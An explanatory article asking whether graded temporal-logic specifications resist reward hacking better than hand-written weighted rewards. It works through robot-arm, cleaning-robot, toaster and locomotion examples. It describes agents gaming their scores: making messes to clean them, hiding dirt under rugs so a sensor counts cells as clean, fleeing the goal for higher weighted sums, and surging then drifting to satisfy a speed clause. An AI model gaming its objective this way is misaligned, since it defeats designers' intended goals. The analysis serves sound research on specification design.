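# Are graded specifications harder to exploit than hand-written rewards?

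## What are the two kinds of score, and what does it mean to exploit one?

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. Many designers compute this score with a hand-written reward, which is a weighted sum of a few quantities they can measure, such as distances or collisions. Others use a graded specification, which consists of a formula stating their requirements in a formal language and the language's rules for scoring how well a behaviour satisfies that formula. Researchers disagree about whether graded specifications are harder for an agent to game.

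*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's environment as a set of states and a set of actions. The state of a robot might be the angles and speeds of its joints, and an action might be a new speed for each joint. Each action moves the environment to a new state, with probabilities that the agent has to discover by acting. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The reward is the number the agent receives at a single step, and the return is the total over a whole run. For a run of fixed length, the return is usually a plain sum. For an endless run, designers multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less and the total stays finite. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

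The return is a proxy, a score the agent works on in place of the designer's intended goal, because usually nobody can compute that goal at every step. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) writes the goal as a function G that gives every state its true worth and the proxy as a function M that gives every state its score. A decision-maker who cannot evaluate G accepts the states whose M reaches some threshold c. Raising c is a simple form of optimization pressure that narrows the choice to fewer and higher-scoring states. In reinforcement learning, training applies the pressure, and longer training or a more capable learner increases it.

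To exploit, or game, a score is to raise it without getting any closer to the intended goal. Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use the common term "reward hacking" for an agent that maximizes its total reward through unwanted or unsafe behaviour. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, repeat the example of an office-cleaning robot that earns points for each mess it clears up, and so may learn to make a mess first. An agent that does badly because it has not yet learned the task is not exploiting the score, since its score is also low.

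### An arm, a goal and two obstacles

Li and colleagues also illustrate both kinds of score with a small task, in which a simulated robot arm with three joints moves in a plane. The agent observes the joint angles, the joint speeds and the position of the arm's tip. It sets the speed of each joint, and the simulation adds random noise to that speed. A run lasts 200 steps. The tip must come within 0.2 of a goal and stay there, and it must keep out of two round obstacles. During training the tip can pass into an obstacle, but this lowers the score.

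Write d for the distance from the tip to the goal, o₁ and o₂ for the distances from the tip to the centres of the obstacles, and r₁ and r₂ for the obstacles' radii. The hand-written reward at each step is

R = −c₁d + c₂(o₁ + o₂)

Being close to the goal raises R, and so does being far from the obstacles. The weights c₁ and c₂ are numbers that the designer has to pick; Li and colleagues searched over a grid of values and reported the best outcome. The radii do not occur in the sum, so nothing special happens to R when the tip crosses an obstacle's edge. (They also tried a coarser hand-written reward: 5 within 0.2 of the goal, −2 inside an obstacle, and 0 everywhere else.)

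The formula for the same task reads, in words:

eventually always (d < 0.2), and always (o₁ > r₁ and o₂ > r₂)

"Eventually always" means that from some moment on, the tip stays within 0.2 of the goal. The three inequalities are the formula's smallest parts, called atoms, and each compares one measurement with a limit. The parts on either side of the first "and" are called clauses, and each states one requirement.

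In ordinary logic, a formula like this is either true or false of a run. Jothimurugan and colleagues treat their specifications that way, giving 1 to a run that satisfies the formula and 0 to any other. This gives a learner little information to learn from, because a run that ends just outside the 0.2 limit earns the same 0 as a run in which the arm never moves. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, give this sparseness as their reason for moving to graded rules. Of the two families of graded rules relevant here, one returns a signed margin and the other returns a degree between 0 and 1.

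### Robustness margins

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its graded rules assign each formula a robustness margin, a number whose sign shows whether the run satisfies the formula and whose size shows by how much. Kapoor and colleagues describe the margin as roughly how far one could disturb the run before the verdict flips. Li and colleagues use their own variant, truncated linear temporal logic, because signal temporal logic as they describe it requires a time limit on every "always" and "eventually", and designers often have no particular deadline in mind. The rules for the margin are otherwise the same.

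The calculation starts with a margin for each atom. For d < 0.2 the margin is 0.2 − d, which is positive inside the limit and negative outside it. For o₁ > r₁ it is o₁ − r₁. When "and" joins two parts, the rule takes the smaller of their margins, because both parts must hold. "Or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over all time steps, like a long "and", and "eventually" takes the maximum, like a long "or".

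In a two-step example from Li and colleagues, a quantity s is 11 and then 5, and the formula is "eventually s < 10". The margins of s < 10 at the two steps are 10 − 11 = −1 and 10 − 5 = 5. The formula's margin is the larger of these, 5, so the run satisfies the formula.

Applied to the arm, the same rules produce the whole score without any further choice by the designer:

margin = min( A, B ), where

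A = the maximum over t of [ the minimum over t′ ≥ t of 0.2 − d(t′) ]

B = the minimum over t of the smaller of o₁(t) − r₁ and o₂(t) − r₂

A margin above zero guarantees that the run satisfies the formula, and a margin below zero guarantees that it does not. The hand-written sum, R, has no such threshold. R is available to the agent at every step, whereas Li and colleagues can compute the margin only after the run ends, and they give it to the agent then as a single reward.

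### Degrees from 0 to 1

The other family goes back to *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965), which deals with classes that have no sharp boundary. An ordinary set either contains a thing or does not, while a fuzzy set has a membership function that assigns each thing a grade from 0 to 1. For the class of numbers "much greater than 1", for example, Zadeh gives 1 the grade 0, 5 the grade 0.01, 10 the grade 0.2, 100 the grade 0.95 and 500 the grade 1. Zadeh calls such a description "precise, albeit subjective", because the function is exact once someone has chosen it, but someone else could have chosen a different one.

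Zadeh defines the intersection of two fuzzy sets by the smaller of the two grades, the union by the larger, and the complement by 1 minus the grade. If one reads the grades as degrees of truth, these become rules for "and", "or" and "not". Adalat and Belardinelli build on a temporal logic that adds time to them in the way already familiar from margins, with a minimum over time for "always" and a maximum for "eventually". Their atoms are membership functions. For a cart that has to balance a pole, "balanced" has the degree

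(0.209 − |angle|) / 0.209

up to an angle of 0.209 radians (about 12 degrees) and 0 beyond it. A perfectly upright pole is balanced to degree 1, and a pole halfway to the limit to degree 0.5. Membership functions can also be flat at the top. In Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *KoGuN*, which uses fuzzy rules to give a learner some human advice, a car's deviation x from the middle of the road is "large" to degree 0.5x − 1, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The degree is 0 up to x = 2 and stays at 1 from x = 4 onwards.

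The two sets of rules differ in how they treat atoms and negation and agree elsewhere:

| Part of the formula | Robustness margin | Degree from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| atom | signed distance from the limit | value of the membership function |
| not A | −A | 1 − A |
| A and B | smaller of A and B | smaller of A and B |
| A or B | larger of A and B | larger of A and B |
| if A then B | larger of −A and B | larger of 1 − A and B |
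| always A | minimum of A over time | minimum of A over time |
| eventually A | maximum of A over time | maximum of A over time |

Both logics also have an "until" operator. For "A until B", the margin rule takes, at each moment, the smaller of B's value at that moment and A's lowest value before it. The highest of these values is the score.

A degree gives a yes-or-no answer only once a threshold is set. Zadeh points out that it makes little sense to ask whether a thing "belongs" to a fuzzy set without first choosing the degree above which it counts as belonging. A margin already has a threshold, which is zero.

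The distinction between graded specifications and hand-written rewards is also less clear in practice than in the definitions. Adalat and Belardinelli let a designer weight several formulas and add up the results. For the cart, they give "eventually always at the goal position" a weight of 2 and "always balanced" a weight of 4. The rules of the logic determine how each formula is turned into a number, but the designer still chooses the weights. Safety requirements are an exception, because once the agent violates one, it receives a fixed penalty, or nothing, for the rest of the run, regardless of the other formulas' values.

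### One movement under three scores

A four-step movement illustrates how the scores work. The goal is at (0, 0), and the obstacles, each with a radius of 0.3, are centred at (0.5, 0.4) and (0.1, −0.7). The tip moves in a straight line through (0.8, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0), then drifts back to (0.15, 0). Both weights in the hand-written reward are 1.

The 0-to-1 score needs membership functions, which someone has to invent. Here, "near" has degree (0.2 − d)/0.2 within the limit and 0 outside it, following the pattern of "balanced". "Clear" is 0 at an obstacle's edge, rises evenly to 1 at a gap of 0.2, and stays at 1 beyond that. The obstacle columns below give the value for the obstacle closer to being hit.

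| Step | d | o₁ | o₂ | R | Goal margin | Obstacle margin | Near | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.69 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.71 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 1.17 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 1 |

The hand-written rewards add up to 3.65. You can't tell from that total alone whether the arm did its job. The total also depends on the weights, and with c₁ = 4 and c₂ = 1 it would be −1.00 for the same movement.

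The robustness margin of "eventually always (d < 0.2)" is the highest of the lowest goal margins from each step onwards. The lowest goal margin is −0.60 from step 1 onwards, −0.30 from step 2 onwards, and 0.05 from steps 3 and 4 onwards, so the highest is 0.05. This always equals the margin at the last step, because every stretch that runs to the end of the movement includes that step, and one stretch consists of it alone. Adalat and Belardinelli use the same fact to simplify "eventually always" to the latest value. The obstacle clause takes the lowest margin over all four steps, which is 0.10. The movement narrowly satisfies the whole formula, with a robustness margin of 0.05, the smaller of the two values.

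The 0-to-1 score is calculated the same way. "Eventually always near" has a degree of 0.25, "always clear" has a degree of 0.5, and the whole formula gets the smaller of the two, 0.25. Wider or narrower membership functions would have given a different number for the same movement.

With both weights in the hand-written reward set to 1, a step at the goal earns 1.35, but a step at (−2, 0), which is far from the goal and even farther from both obstacles, earns 2.75. If the arm can reach that point, a well-trained agent will exploit the reward by going there and staying, and its return will be higher than that of an agent that does the task. Making c₁ more than twice c₂ removes this exploit. Moving the tip a distance x from the goal increases the sum of its distances to the obstacles by at most 2x, so with those weights no position earns more than the goal. But the designer has to notice the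 problem first or happen to find good weights by search.

The formula does not have this flaw, because a tip at (−2, 0) has a goal margin of −1.8, but it is still a proxy. All three scores measure only the tip of the arm, so none of them penalizes an arm that rests its elbow inside an obstacle while the tip sits at the goal. If the designer wanted the whole arm to stay clear, and putting the elbow inside the obstacle brings the tip closer to the goal, then the agent has raised its score on a graded specification at the expense of the intended goal.

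### Goodhart's law

Such failures are generally named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways optimization can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

- Regressional Goodhart: whoever chooses the highest score also chooses the cases in which the score errs upwards, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone and finds them less gifted than their height had promised.
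- Extremal Goodhart: optimization reaches unusual cases in which the score no longer follows the goal, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can withstand and the gauge starts to read low.
- Causal Goodhart: somebody acts on the proxy in a way that does not carry over to the goal, as when a teacher alters the grades and the pupils have learned nothing more.
- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent with aims of its own manipulates the proxy, as in the story of the colonial bounty on dead cobras, which people collected by breeding cobras.

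The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which adds that the four kinds tend to appear at different levels of optimization, with the regressional kind first. It singles out the extremal kind as hard to foresee, because a proxy may show no sign of trouble under weak optimization and then fail abruptly under strong optimization. The list sorts cases but is not a theory. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) notes that the list does not fully formalise the problem, and cites later work in which the outcome depends on how thick the tails of the goal and of the error are, that is, how often each takes extreme values.

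The dispute over graded specifications is about the regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart's law. Both can arise just from selecting by a score, as training does when it favors one policy for the arm over another, and neither requires a second party with its own plans.

Researchers on one side of the debate work with formal languages and present them as a remedy for reward hacking. In *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) say that safe AI needs "rewards with formal semantics", and that such rewards avoid misspecification and reward hacking. Kapoor and colleagues write that temporal logics have addressed reward hacking. Ambadkar, in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (a separate work with the same title as the tutorial), presents formal specifications as a principled alternative to rewards that are prone to it.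 They all hold that a formula has an explicit meaning, which a weighted sum lacks.

The opposing position applies to every proxy, not only formulas. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that any inexact measure must diverge from the goal at its high end. Demski and Garrabrant argue that optimization amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. On this view, a formula is a more exact statement of what people want, but it still differs from what they really want.

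## Why might explicit semantics make a score harder to game?

The case for graded specifications starts from the argument by Li and colleagues that ad-hoc rewards fail to capture the meaning of a complex task, so a policy can earn the maximum reward without doing the task. In *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Li, Ma and Belta (2017) blame the usual weighted sum in particular, calling it "semantically ambiguous" because the behaviour it rewards depends on the weights.

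Jothimurugan and colleagues add that anyone who writes a reward is both stating the task and guiding the learner towards it. For a warehouse robot that moves boxes, the designer has to decide when to give a reward, how large the collision penalty should be relative to the delivery reward, and how finely to reward partial progress. These choices affect how fast the robot learns, but they can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. The formula "eventually at the target, and always clear of obstacles" only states the task.

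In one of their examples, the two jobs conflict. An agent can take one of two routes to a target. The short route reaches it in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a trap. The slow route leads to a waiting state, from which the agent has a 1% chance of moving on to the target at each step, so it is certain to arrive eventually. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step at the target, with a discount factor of 0.9. The expected return is 4.5 for the short route and 0.74 for the slow one, so a well-trained agent will take the short route and halve its chance of ever reaching the target. Under the formula "eventually at the target", the slow route ranks higher because it satisfies the formula with probability 1.

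Most learning algorithms still need rewards, so someone has to translate the formula into them. Jothimurugan and colleagues report a proof that for some formulas about endless runs, no discounted reward leads to the right policy in every environment. For runs of a fixed length, the reward can simply be 1 at the end if the formula holds and 0 otherwise.

Recent work repeats the general claim. *Jaxolotl* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for agents that follow temporal-logic instructions, contrasts natural language, which is flexible but ambiguous, with the precise semantics of temporal logic. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, write that formal methods promise "reduced susceptibility to adversarial exploitation", though this is a hope rather than a finding. Whether it is reasonable depends on which exploits the rules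 for scoring a formula prevent.

### What a positive margin guarantees

The sign of a robustness margin reliably shows whether a formula holds, because every scoring rule keeps the sign correct. An atom's margin is positive exactly when the atom holds. "And" and "always" take the smallest margin, which is positive exactly when all of the margins are, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest, which is positive exactly when at least one is. "Not" flips the sign. This works for a formula of any length, except that a margin of exactly zero doesn't show whether the formula holds.

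The guarantee can fail if the learner trains on an approximation of the margin. Minimum and maximum have sharp corners, which get in the way of methods that follow a slope, so Li, Ma and Belta replace them with smooth functions. In place of the maximum of x₁, …, x_N they use

(1/β) · log( exp(βx₁) + … + exp(βx_N) )

where a larger β gives a closer fit. They prove that this exceeds the true maximum by at most (log N)/β. Take "eventually (d < 0.2)" over 200 steps with β = 50, so that the error can reach 0.106. An arm that hovers at a distance of 0.25 for the whole run has a true margin of −0.05 but a smoothed score of about 0.056. The score is positive and the formula is false. A designer who knows the bound can ask for a smoothed score above 0.106, or raise β.

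Even with an exact margin, the guarantee covers only the formula. Li, Ma and Belta describe reward hacking as a rise in return that need not mean better satisfaction of the task specification. A margin is computed from that specification, so it is immune to reward hacking in this sense almost by definition. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses the term differently. It often applies the term to an agent that optimizes the objective exactly as specified when the designers intended something else, and it also includes agents that exploit glitches in the environment. A margin is not immune to reward hacking in this sense. For example, an arm that reaches the goal through a bug in the simulated physics still gets a good margin.

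A formula can also hold vacuously, meaning that one of its clauses has no effect on whether it is satisfied. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) audits trained policies for such clauses.

### Success on one clause cannot pay for failure on another

A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that enough success on one requirement makes up for failure on another. The minimum rule doesn't allow this. The table shows the difference for the arm that earns more by staying far from its goal, comparing an arm at rest at the goal with one far from both the goal and the obstacles. Both weights are again 1, but each obstacle is now 0.5 from the goal and has a radius of 0.1.

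| Position of the tip | Distance to goal | Distance to each obstacle | Weighted sum | Goal margin | Obstacle margin | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Fled | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | −1.3 | 1.5 | −1.3 |

The arm scores higher under the sum when it flees, because its distance from each obstacle is counted separately. It loses 1.5 for leaving the goal but gains 1.1 for each of the two obstacles. The extra clearance doesn't raise the score under the minimum rule, because the score is that of the worse clause, which is now the goal clause.

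The exploit does not depend on these particular distances. Let a₁ and a₂ be the distances from the goal to the two obstacles. If the tip moves a distance x away from the goal in any direction, its distance to the first obstacle is at least x − a₁, and to the second at least x − a₂. Its reward is then at least −c₁x + c₂(2x − a₁ − a₂), compared with c₂(a₁ + a₂) at the goal. The gain from fleeing is therefore at least

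(2c₂ − c₁)x − 2c₂(a₁ + a₂)

Whenever 2c₂ exceeds c₁, the first part grows with x and eventually outweighs the second, so moving away from the goal scores higher than reaching it if the arm can extend far enough. In the example the gain is at least x − 2, so any point more than 2 from the goal scores higher than the goal itself, and in some directions a shorter distance is enough. If 2c₂ is only slightly larger than c₁, the tip may have to move farther than the arm can reach.

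Weights that are safe for one task may be unsafe for the next. In Li and colleagues' second task, the arm has to visit three goals in order and avoid three obstacles. Their hand-written reward subtracts c₁ times the distance to the next goal, then adds c₂ times the summed distances to the two other goals and c₃ times the summed distances to the obstacles. By the same reasoning, fleeing earns more reward in the long run if 2c₂ + 3c₃ exceeds c₁. Setting c₁ = 2.5 and c₂ = 1 would be safe in the first task, but keeping those values in the second and setting c₃ = 1 brings the exploit back, because 5 is more than 2.5. By contrast, adding a clause to a formula with "and" can lower a run's margin or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

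A designer can get the same effect without logic by giving the arm a reward at every step equal to the smallest of 0.2 − d, o₁ − 0.1 and o₂ − 0.1. This hand-written reward punishes fleeing just as the formula does. The formal language lets a program build the score. Li and colleagues make this point about their longer formulas, whose scores nest minima and maxima in ways that would be hard to design by hand.

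Their own paper has an example of the difficulty. In a task where a robot puts bread in a toaster, one clause of the formula is "always, not (touching the table or the toaster)". Under the rules, the clause's margin at each moment is the smaller of the gripper's clearances from the table and the toaster, since it has to avoid both. The score as printed takes the larger, so the clause would stay positive for a gripper that hits the toaster but not the table. This is probably a misprint, because according to the paper the score is generated from the rules, but a designer who typed in the printed version by hand would introduce a loophole.

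The minimum rule protects only the requirements that a designer wrote down and joined by "and". For example, an arm with its elbow in an obstacle still scores 0.2 if its tip is at the goal. A high score on one formula can also offset a low score on another when a designer adds up several weighted formulas, as Adalat and Belardinelli do for the cart, although other scores still can't offset a failed safety clause in their design. The minimum rule has other faults too, such as hiding progress on every clause except the worst.

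### Credit for an achievement only once

A cleaning robot that makes messes to clean them exploits a reward that adds up events. Suppose an office has three messes and the robot earns 1 for each mess it cleans. A robot that cleans only those three earns 3, while one that also makes and cleans ten more earns 13.

The specification "eventually always (fewer than 1 mess)" gives the same two robots equal scores. The margin at each step is 1 minus the number of messes, and "eventually always" takes the margin at the last step. Both robots end with a clean office, so both score 1. The ten extra messes do not raise the score, because "eventually" takes a maximum over time, and a maximum does not grow when the same value occurs again.

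Adalat and Belardinelli's system gives rewards during the run instead of at the end, but repetition still earns nothing extra. It stores the highest value so far and gives that value as the reward at every step. Suppose the specification is "eventually clean", with a degree of 1 for a clean office and 0 otherwise. A robot that finishes at step 10 of 100 receives a reward of 1 at 91 steps, and one that finishes at step 50 receives it at 51. The robot has a reason to finish early but no reason to clean twice. It also has no reason to keep the office clean afterwards, since the maximum cannot fall. A designer who wants the office to stay clean has to write "eventually always".

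Under these formulas, the robot gains nothing by making a mess, but it isn't forbidden to make one. Spilling coffee doesn't lower its score as long as it wipes up the spill in time. A designer who wants to prevent spills has to add a clause against them.

Giving credit only once also does not fix a bad atom. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a simulated room of 25 cells, four of them dirty, with a bin for the dirt. The robot can vacuum up one load at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can put a rug over the dirt. A simple sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, including those covered by a rug. The training reward is hand-written, but it already gives credit only once because it equals the change in the sensor's count. If the robot could dirty a cell, it would lose exactly the reward it had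 gained by cleaning that cell. The trained robot used the rug twice and delivered no dirt to the bin.

A formula based on the same sensor would have done no better, because "Eventually always (no cell looks dirty)" is true of a room with dirt hidden under four rugs. Osei also scripted a robot to cover everything it finds and tested it on 20 random layouts. The robot reached the highest possible sensor count every time, even though the bin was empty.

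Osei's repair is hand-written too. It charges the robot a penalty of 2 for each use of the rug and for any load still on board at the end. Osei proves that in this room, over any run,

rise in sensor count = loads delivered + number of charges

because each piece of dirt that stops looking dirty ends up in the bin, under a rug or still on board. If a designer stopped the robot from ever incurring more than K charges, the number of loads delivered would be at least the rise in the sensor count minus K. With the penalty in place, the trained robot stopped using the rug, delivered two of the four loads and was carrying a third when time ran out. The penalty does not deserve all the credit, since half of each training batch came from recorded demonstrations of honest cleaning.

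This guarantee is stronger than the one given by the sign of a margin, because it concerns the intended goal itself. Osei could prove it only because the room is simple enough to list every way of fooling the sensor. Someone with the same knowledge could have written "always, no rug over dirt" into a formula, but neither notation supplies that knowledge.

### What one can work out before training

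Because a formula has a fixed grammar, a program can analyze it before any agent acts. Adalat and Belardinelli's software recognizes a safety requirement from its form alone, so the designer doesn't have to label the clauses that carry a veto. The software moves every "not" inwards so that each applies only to an atom, then checks that the formula contains no "until", counting "eventually" as a kind of "until".

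Formal methods also include model checking, which can give a stronger guarantee than falsification. Falsification only searches for a violation, so finding none does not prove that none exists. A model checker, as Manganaris and colleagues describe it, goes through every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms that all of them satisfy the formula or returns one that does not. But it requires a model of the environment, and reinforcement learning usually starts without one.

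Programs can also rewrite formulas and prove how the new version relates to the old. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, do this for formulas too coarse to learn from. In one example, an agent crosses a nine-room building through a middle region, part of which is a trap with no way out. Their program, AutoSpec, samples runs, finds the starting points in the middle region from which the agent fails, and removes them from the region. Any run that passes through the smaller region also passes through the larger one, so a run that satisfies the new formula must satisfy the old one. AutoSpec can also shrink a target or a safe area, add a waypoint, or look for an alternative path. The paper proves the same implication for all of these changes.

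In a thesis overview of this work, Ambadkar writes that the refined specification "remains true to the user's original intent". The proof shows only that the refined formula respects the original formula. If the original left out the elbow, the proof does not guarantee that the refined one includes it. Ambadkar and colleagues themselves list inaccurate labelling of states as "at the goal" or "unsafe" among the difficulties of the whole approach.

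### A lower bound on the chance of success

*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) gives the most ambitious guarantee, which connects a trained policy's score with its probability of satisfying the formula. In the paper, a task is a tree with temporal-logic formulas at its leaves, joined by operators such as "first this, then that" and "at least two of these three". The tree has a robustness margin like any other formula.

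Their reward has three parts. The main part is the change in the margin from one step to the next, where the margin is computed on the run so far. The second part is a penalty for each step at which the agent is breaking a safety rule. The third part rewards progress on each of several parallel requirements, but it is designed so that its total over a whole run depends only on the starting state.

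Write Φ₀ for the margin at the start and Φ_N for the margin at the end. Leaving out discounting and the scale factor, the changes add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_N − Φ_{N−1}) = Φ_N − Φ₀

since everything in between cancels. Let S be the total safety penalty, which is zero or negative, and let U = Φ_N + S. The agent's return is then U minus a constant that it cannot influence, so training for the highest expected return is training for the highest expected U.

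The bound takes three more steps. On a run that violates the specification, Φ_N is at most 0, and so U is at most 0. On a run that satisfies it, U is at most U\*, the highest value that any possible run attains. If p is the probability that the policy satisfies the specification, the average of U can therefore be no more than p · U\* + (1 − p) · 0, which gives

p ≥ (expected U) / U\*

For the arm, U\* is at most 0.2, because 0.2 − d cannot exceed 0.2. We can get this limit from the formula before training, and overestimating U\* would only weaken the bound. A policy with an average U of 0.15 satisfies the formula in at least 75% of runs.

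The bound assumes runs of limited length and a U\* that is finite and above zero, so at least one possible run must do better than merely not fail. It holds for any weights on the two additions, but it can be far below the true success rate. For example, a policy that succeeds in 95% of runs with a margin of 0.19 and ends at −1.3 in the rest has an average of about 0.116, for which the bound guarantees a success rate of only 58%.

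Krsmanović and Finkbeiner show that, under stricter conditions, every policy with the highest expected return satisfies the specification with probability 1. The environment must have no randomness, the agent must have finitely many actions, and a run with U above zero must exist from practically every starting state. They point out that the guarantee fails in a random environment, because a policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin can outscore one that always succeeds narrowly. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) therefore turns the formula into an automaton, which tracks which obligations are still open and for how long, and trains on a reward derived from it instead of on the expected margin. The expected total of this reward is at most 1, and any policy that reaches 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

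A weighted sum does not by itself support this kind of bound. The fleeing arm fails the task and earns 1.7, while the arm that succeeds earns 1.0, so a high average is not evidence of success. But Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's proof uses logic only to show that failed runs score zero or less. A hand-written reward with that property, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, would support the same bound.

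The bound does not carry over to the designer's intended goal, because every run that fails that goal would also have to score zero or less. An arm with its elbow in the obstacle fails the goal but can score 0.2, the highest possible value. A policy that does this on every run has an average U of 0.2, so the bound correctly gives a 100% probability that it satisfies the formula.

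## What have direct comparisons of the two found?

A direct comparison trains the same learning algorithm on the same task twice, once with a graded specification and once with a hand-written reward, and compares how well the two agents do the task. The results are mixed. Formulas did better in early experiments with robot arms, but hand-written rewards did better on most tasks of a 12-task benchmark. In two studies from 2026, formal rules did better, mainly on the harder versions of the tasks. Several of these results also depend on how performance is measured.

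### Robot arms and a slice of bread

Li and colleagues made their first comparisons in 2016 with the simulated three-jointed arm. Their learner ran the arm 20 or 30 times (the paper gives both numbers), gave more weight to the higher-scoring runs, and shifted the policy a limited distance towards them. It repeated this 200 times for the one-goal task and 500 times for the task with three goals in a fixed order. They trained every agent from four random seeds.

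To help the hand-written rewards, they tuned the weights of the weighted sum and also tried a version of the learner that uses the reward at each step, but the second change made little difference.

The tuned weighted sum did about as well as the formula on the one-goal task, but the formula did far better on the three-goal task. The arm learned nothing useful there from the coarse hand-written reward, which gave 5 for visiting the goals in the right order and −5 for the wrong order, because it received that reward too rarely.

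The third experiment was the task of putting bread in a toaster, on a physical Baxter robot. Besides the clause against touching the table or the toaster, the formula required the robot eventually to reach the slot, to keep its gripper closed until then, and to keep it open from then on. The hand-written reward at each step was

−c₁ · (distance to slot) + c₂ · (distance to toaster) − c₃ · (gripper error)

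The gripper error is how far the gripper is from fully closed until the hand has come within 3 centimetres of the slot, and how far it is from fully open afterwards. Each robot trained for 800 runs of about six seconds. During training, Li and colleagues removed the toaster and lowered the score whenever the hand entered the space it would occupy. In the simulated tasks, they had found that an arm learns better this way than when a run ends at the first contact with an obstacle.

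The robot trained on the formula succeeded in all 10 test trials. The other robot failed the task because it had not learned when to open its gripper. Li and colleagues blame the weights, which they had tuned by hand because they could not run an exhaustive search on a real robot. The gripper's position runs from 0 to 100 while the distances are small numbers, so a poor choice of c₃ can make the gripper term outweigh the other two. The minimum rule has the same mismatch, and Li and colleagues also had to rescale the gripper's margins by hand to fit the others.

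This is good evidence that the formula was easier to learn from, but not that the second robot exploited its reward. The count of failed trials does not distinguish a robot that exploits its reward, which fails the task with a high return, from one that has not finished learning, which fails with a low return.

### Whose measure decides the winner?

Li and colleagues plotted all their learning curves in units of the formula's margin. For the agents trained on hand-written rewards, they computed the margin of each run and compared the averages. They did this because returns on different scales are not comparable, and the margin was the only score they used whose meaning does not depend on chosen weights.

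The choice of units still favours the formula. If training on a score succeeds fully, no policy can have a higher expected score than the one it finds. This is true even of a bad score. If Li and colleagues had plotted the curves in units of a weighted sum with badly chosen weights, an agent that fled from its goal would have scored higher than one that did the task.

The average margin also differs from the success rate. An arm that stops 0.02 from the goal has a goal margin of 0.18, and one that stops 0.19 away has a margin of 0.01, although both satisfy the clause. Averaging can even rank a policy that always fails above one that usually succeeds. Suppose one policy ends nine runs in ten with a margin of 0.05 and the tenth with −1.3, for an average of −0.085. A second policy that always ends just outside the limit, with a margin of −0.05, never succeeds but has a higher average. Li and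 colleagues avoided this problem in the toaster trials by counting successes.

Training rarely succeeds fully, so the built-in advantage can disappear. Bozkurt and colleagues trained some agents on the margin itself and others on the reward from their automaton, using the same formulas. The agents trained on the automaton's reward generally reached higher margins. Agents can therefore do better on one measure by training on another that is easier to learn from, so the weighted sum deserves more credit for its tie on the one-goal arm task than it seems to.

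Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, provide numbers on how much the choice of measure matters. They trained six simulated bodies to move forwards, using formulas such as "keep reaching a certain forward speed, and never fall". They mainly compared five rules for scoring a formula, including the ordinary minimum rule and their own blended rule, under which "and" gives a value between the minimum and the average of its clauses. They tested each trained controller with 100 random seeds and measured its margin with the minimum rule, whichever rule it was trained with.

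| Body | Average margin, trained on minimum rule | Average margin, trained on blended rule | Distance, trained on minimum rule | Distance, trained on blended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.71 | 0.59 | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| Ant | 0.32 | 0.30 | 35.0 | 85.0 |
| Humanoid | 0.28 | 0.27 | 6.7 | 26.8 |
| Swimmer | 0.37 | 0.37 | −1.6 | 7.2 |

The minimum rule wins or ties on all four bodies when judged by margin, but it loses on all four when judged by distance, by a factor of two or more on the first three. The benchmarks' designers want the body to move forwards as fast as possible without falling, so distance is closer to the intended goal. Singh and Saha attribute the discrepancy to the safety clause, whose margin stays within a narrow range and is usually the smallest. The margin of the whole formula therefore mostly reflects how comfortably the body stays upright, and moving faster reduces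 that margin.

The swimmer trained on the minimum rule has the same average margin as the one it is compared with, but it ends up behind its starting point. Its formula requires a forward speed above 0.1 at some moment within 15 steps, which a swimmer can achieve by surging forwards and drifting back. Singh and Saha did not set out to study gaming, but their swimmer got a positive average score on a graded specification without meeting the goal.

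### Twelve tasks with a hidden measure

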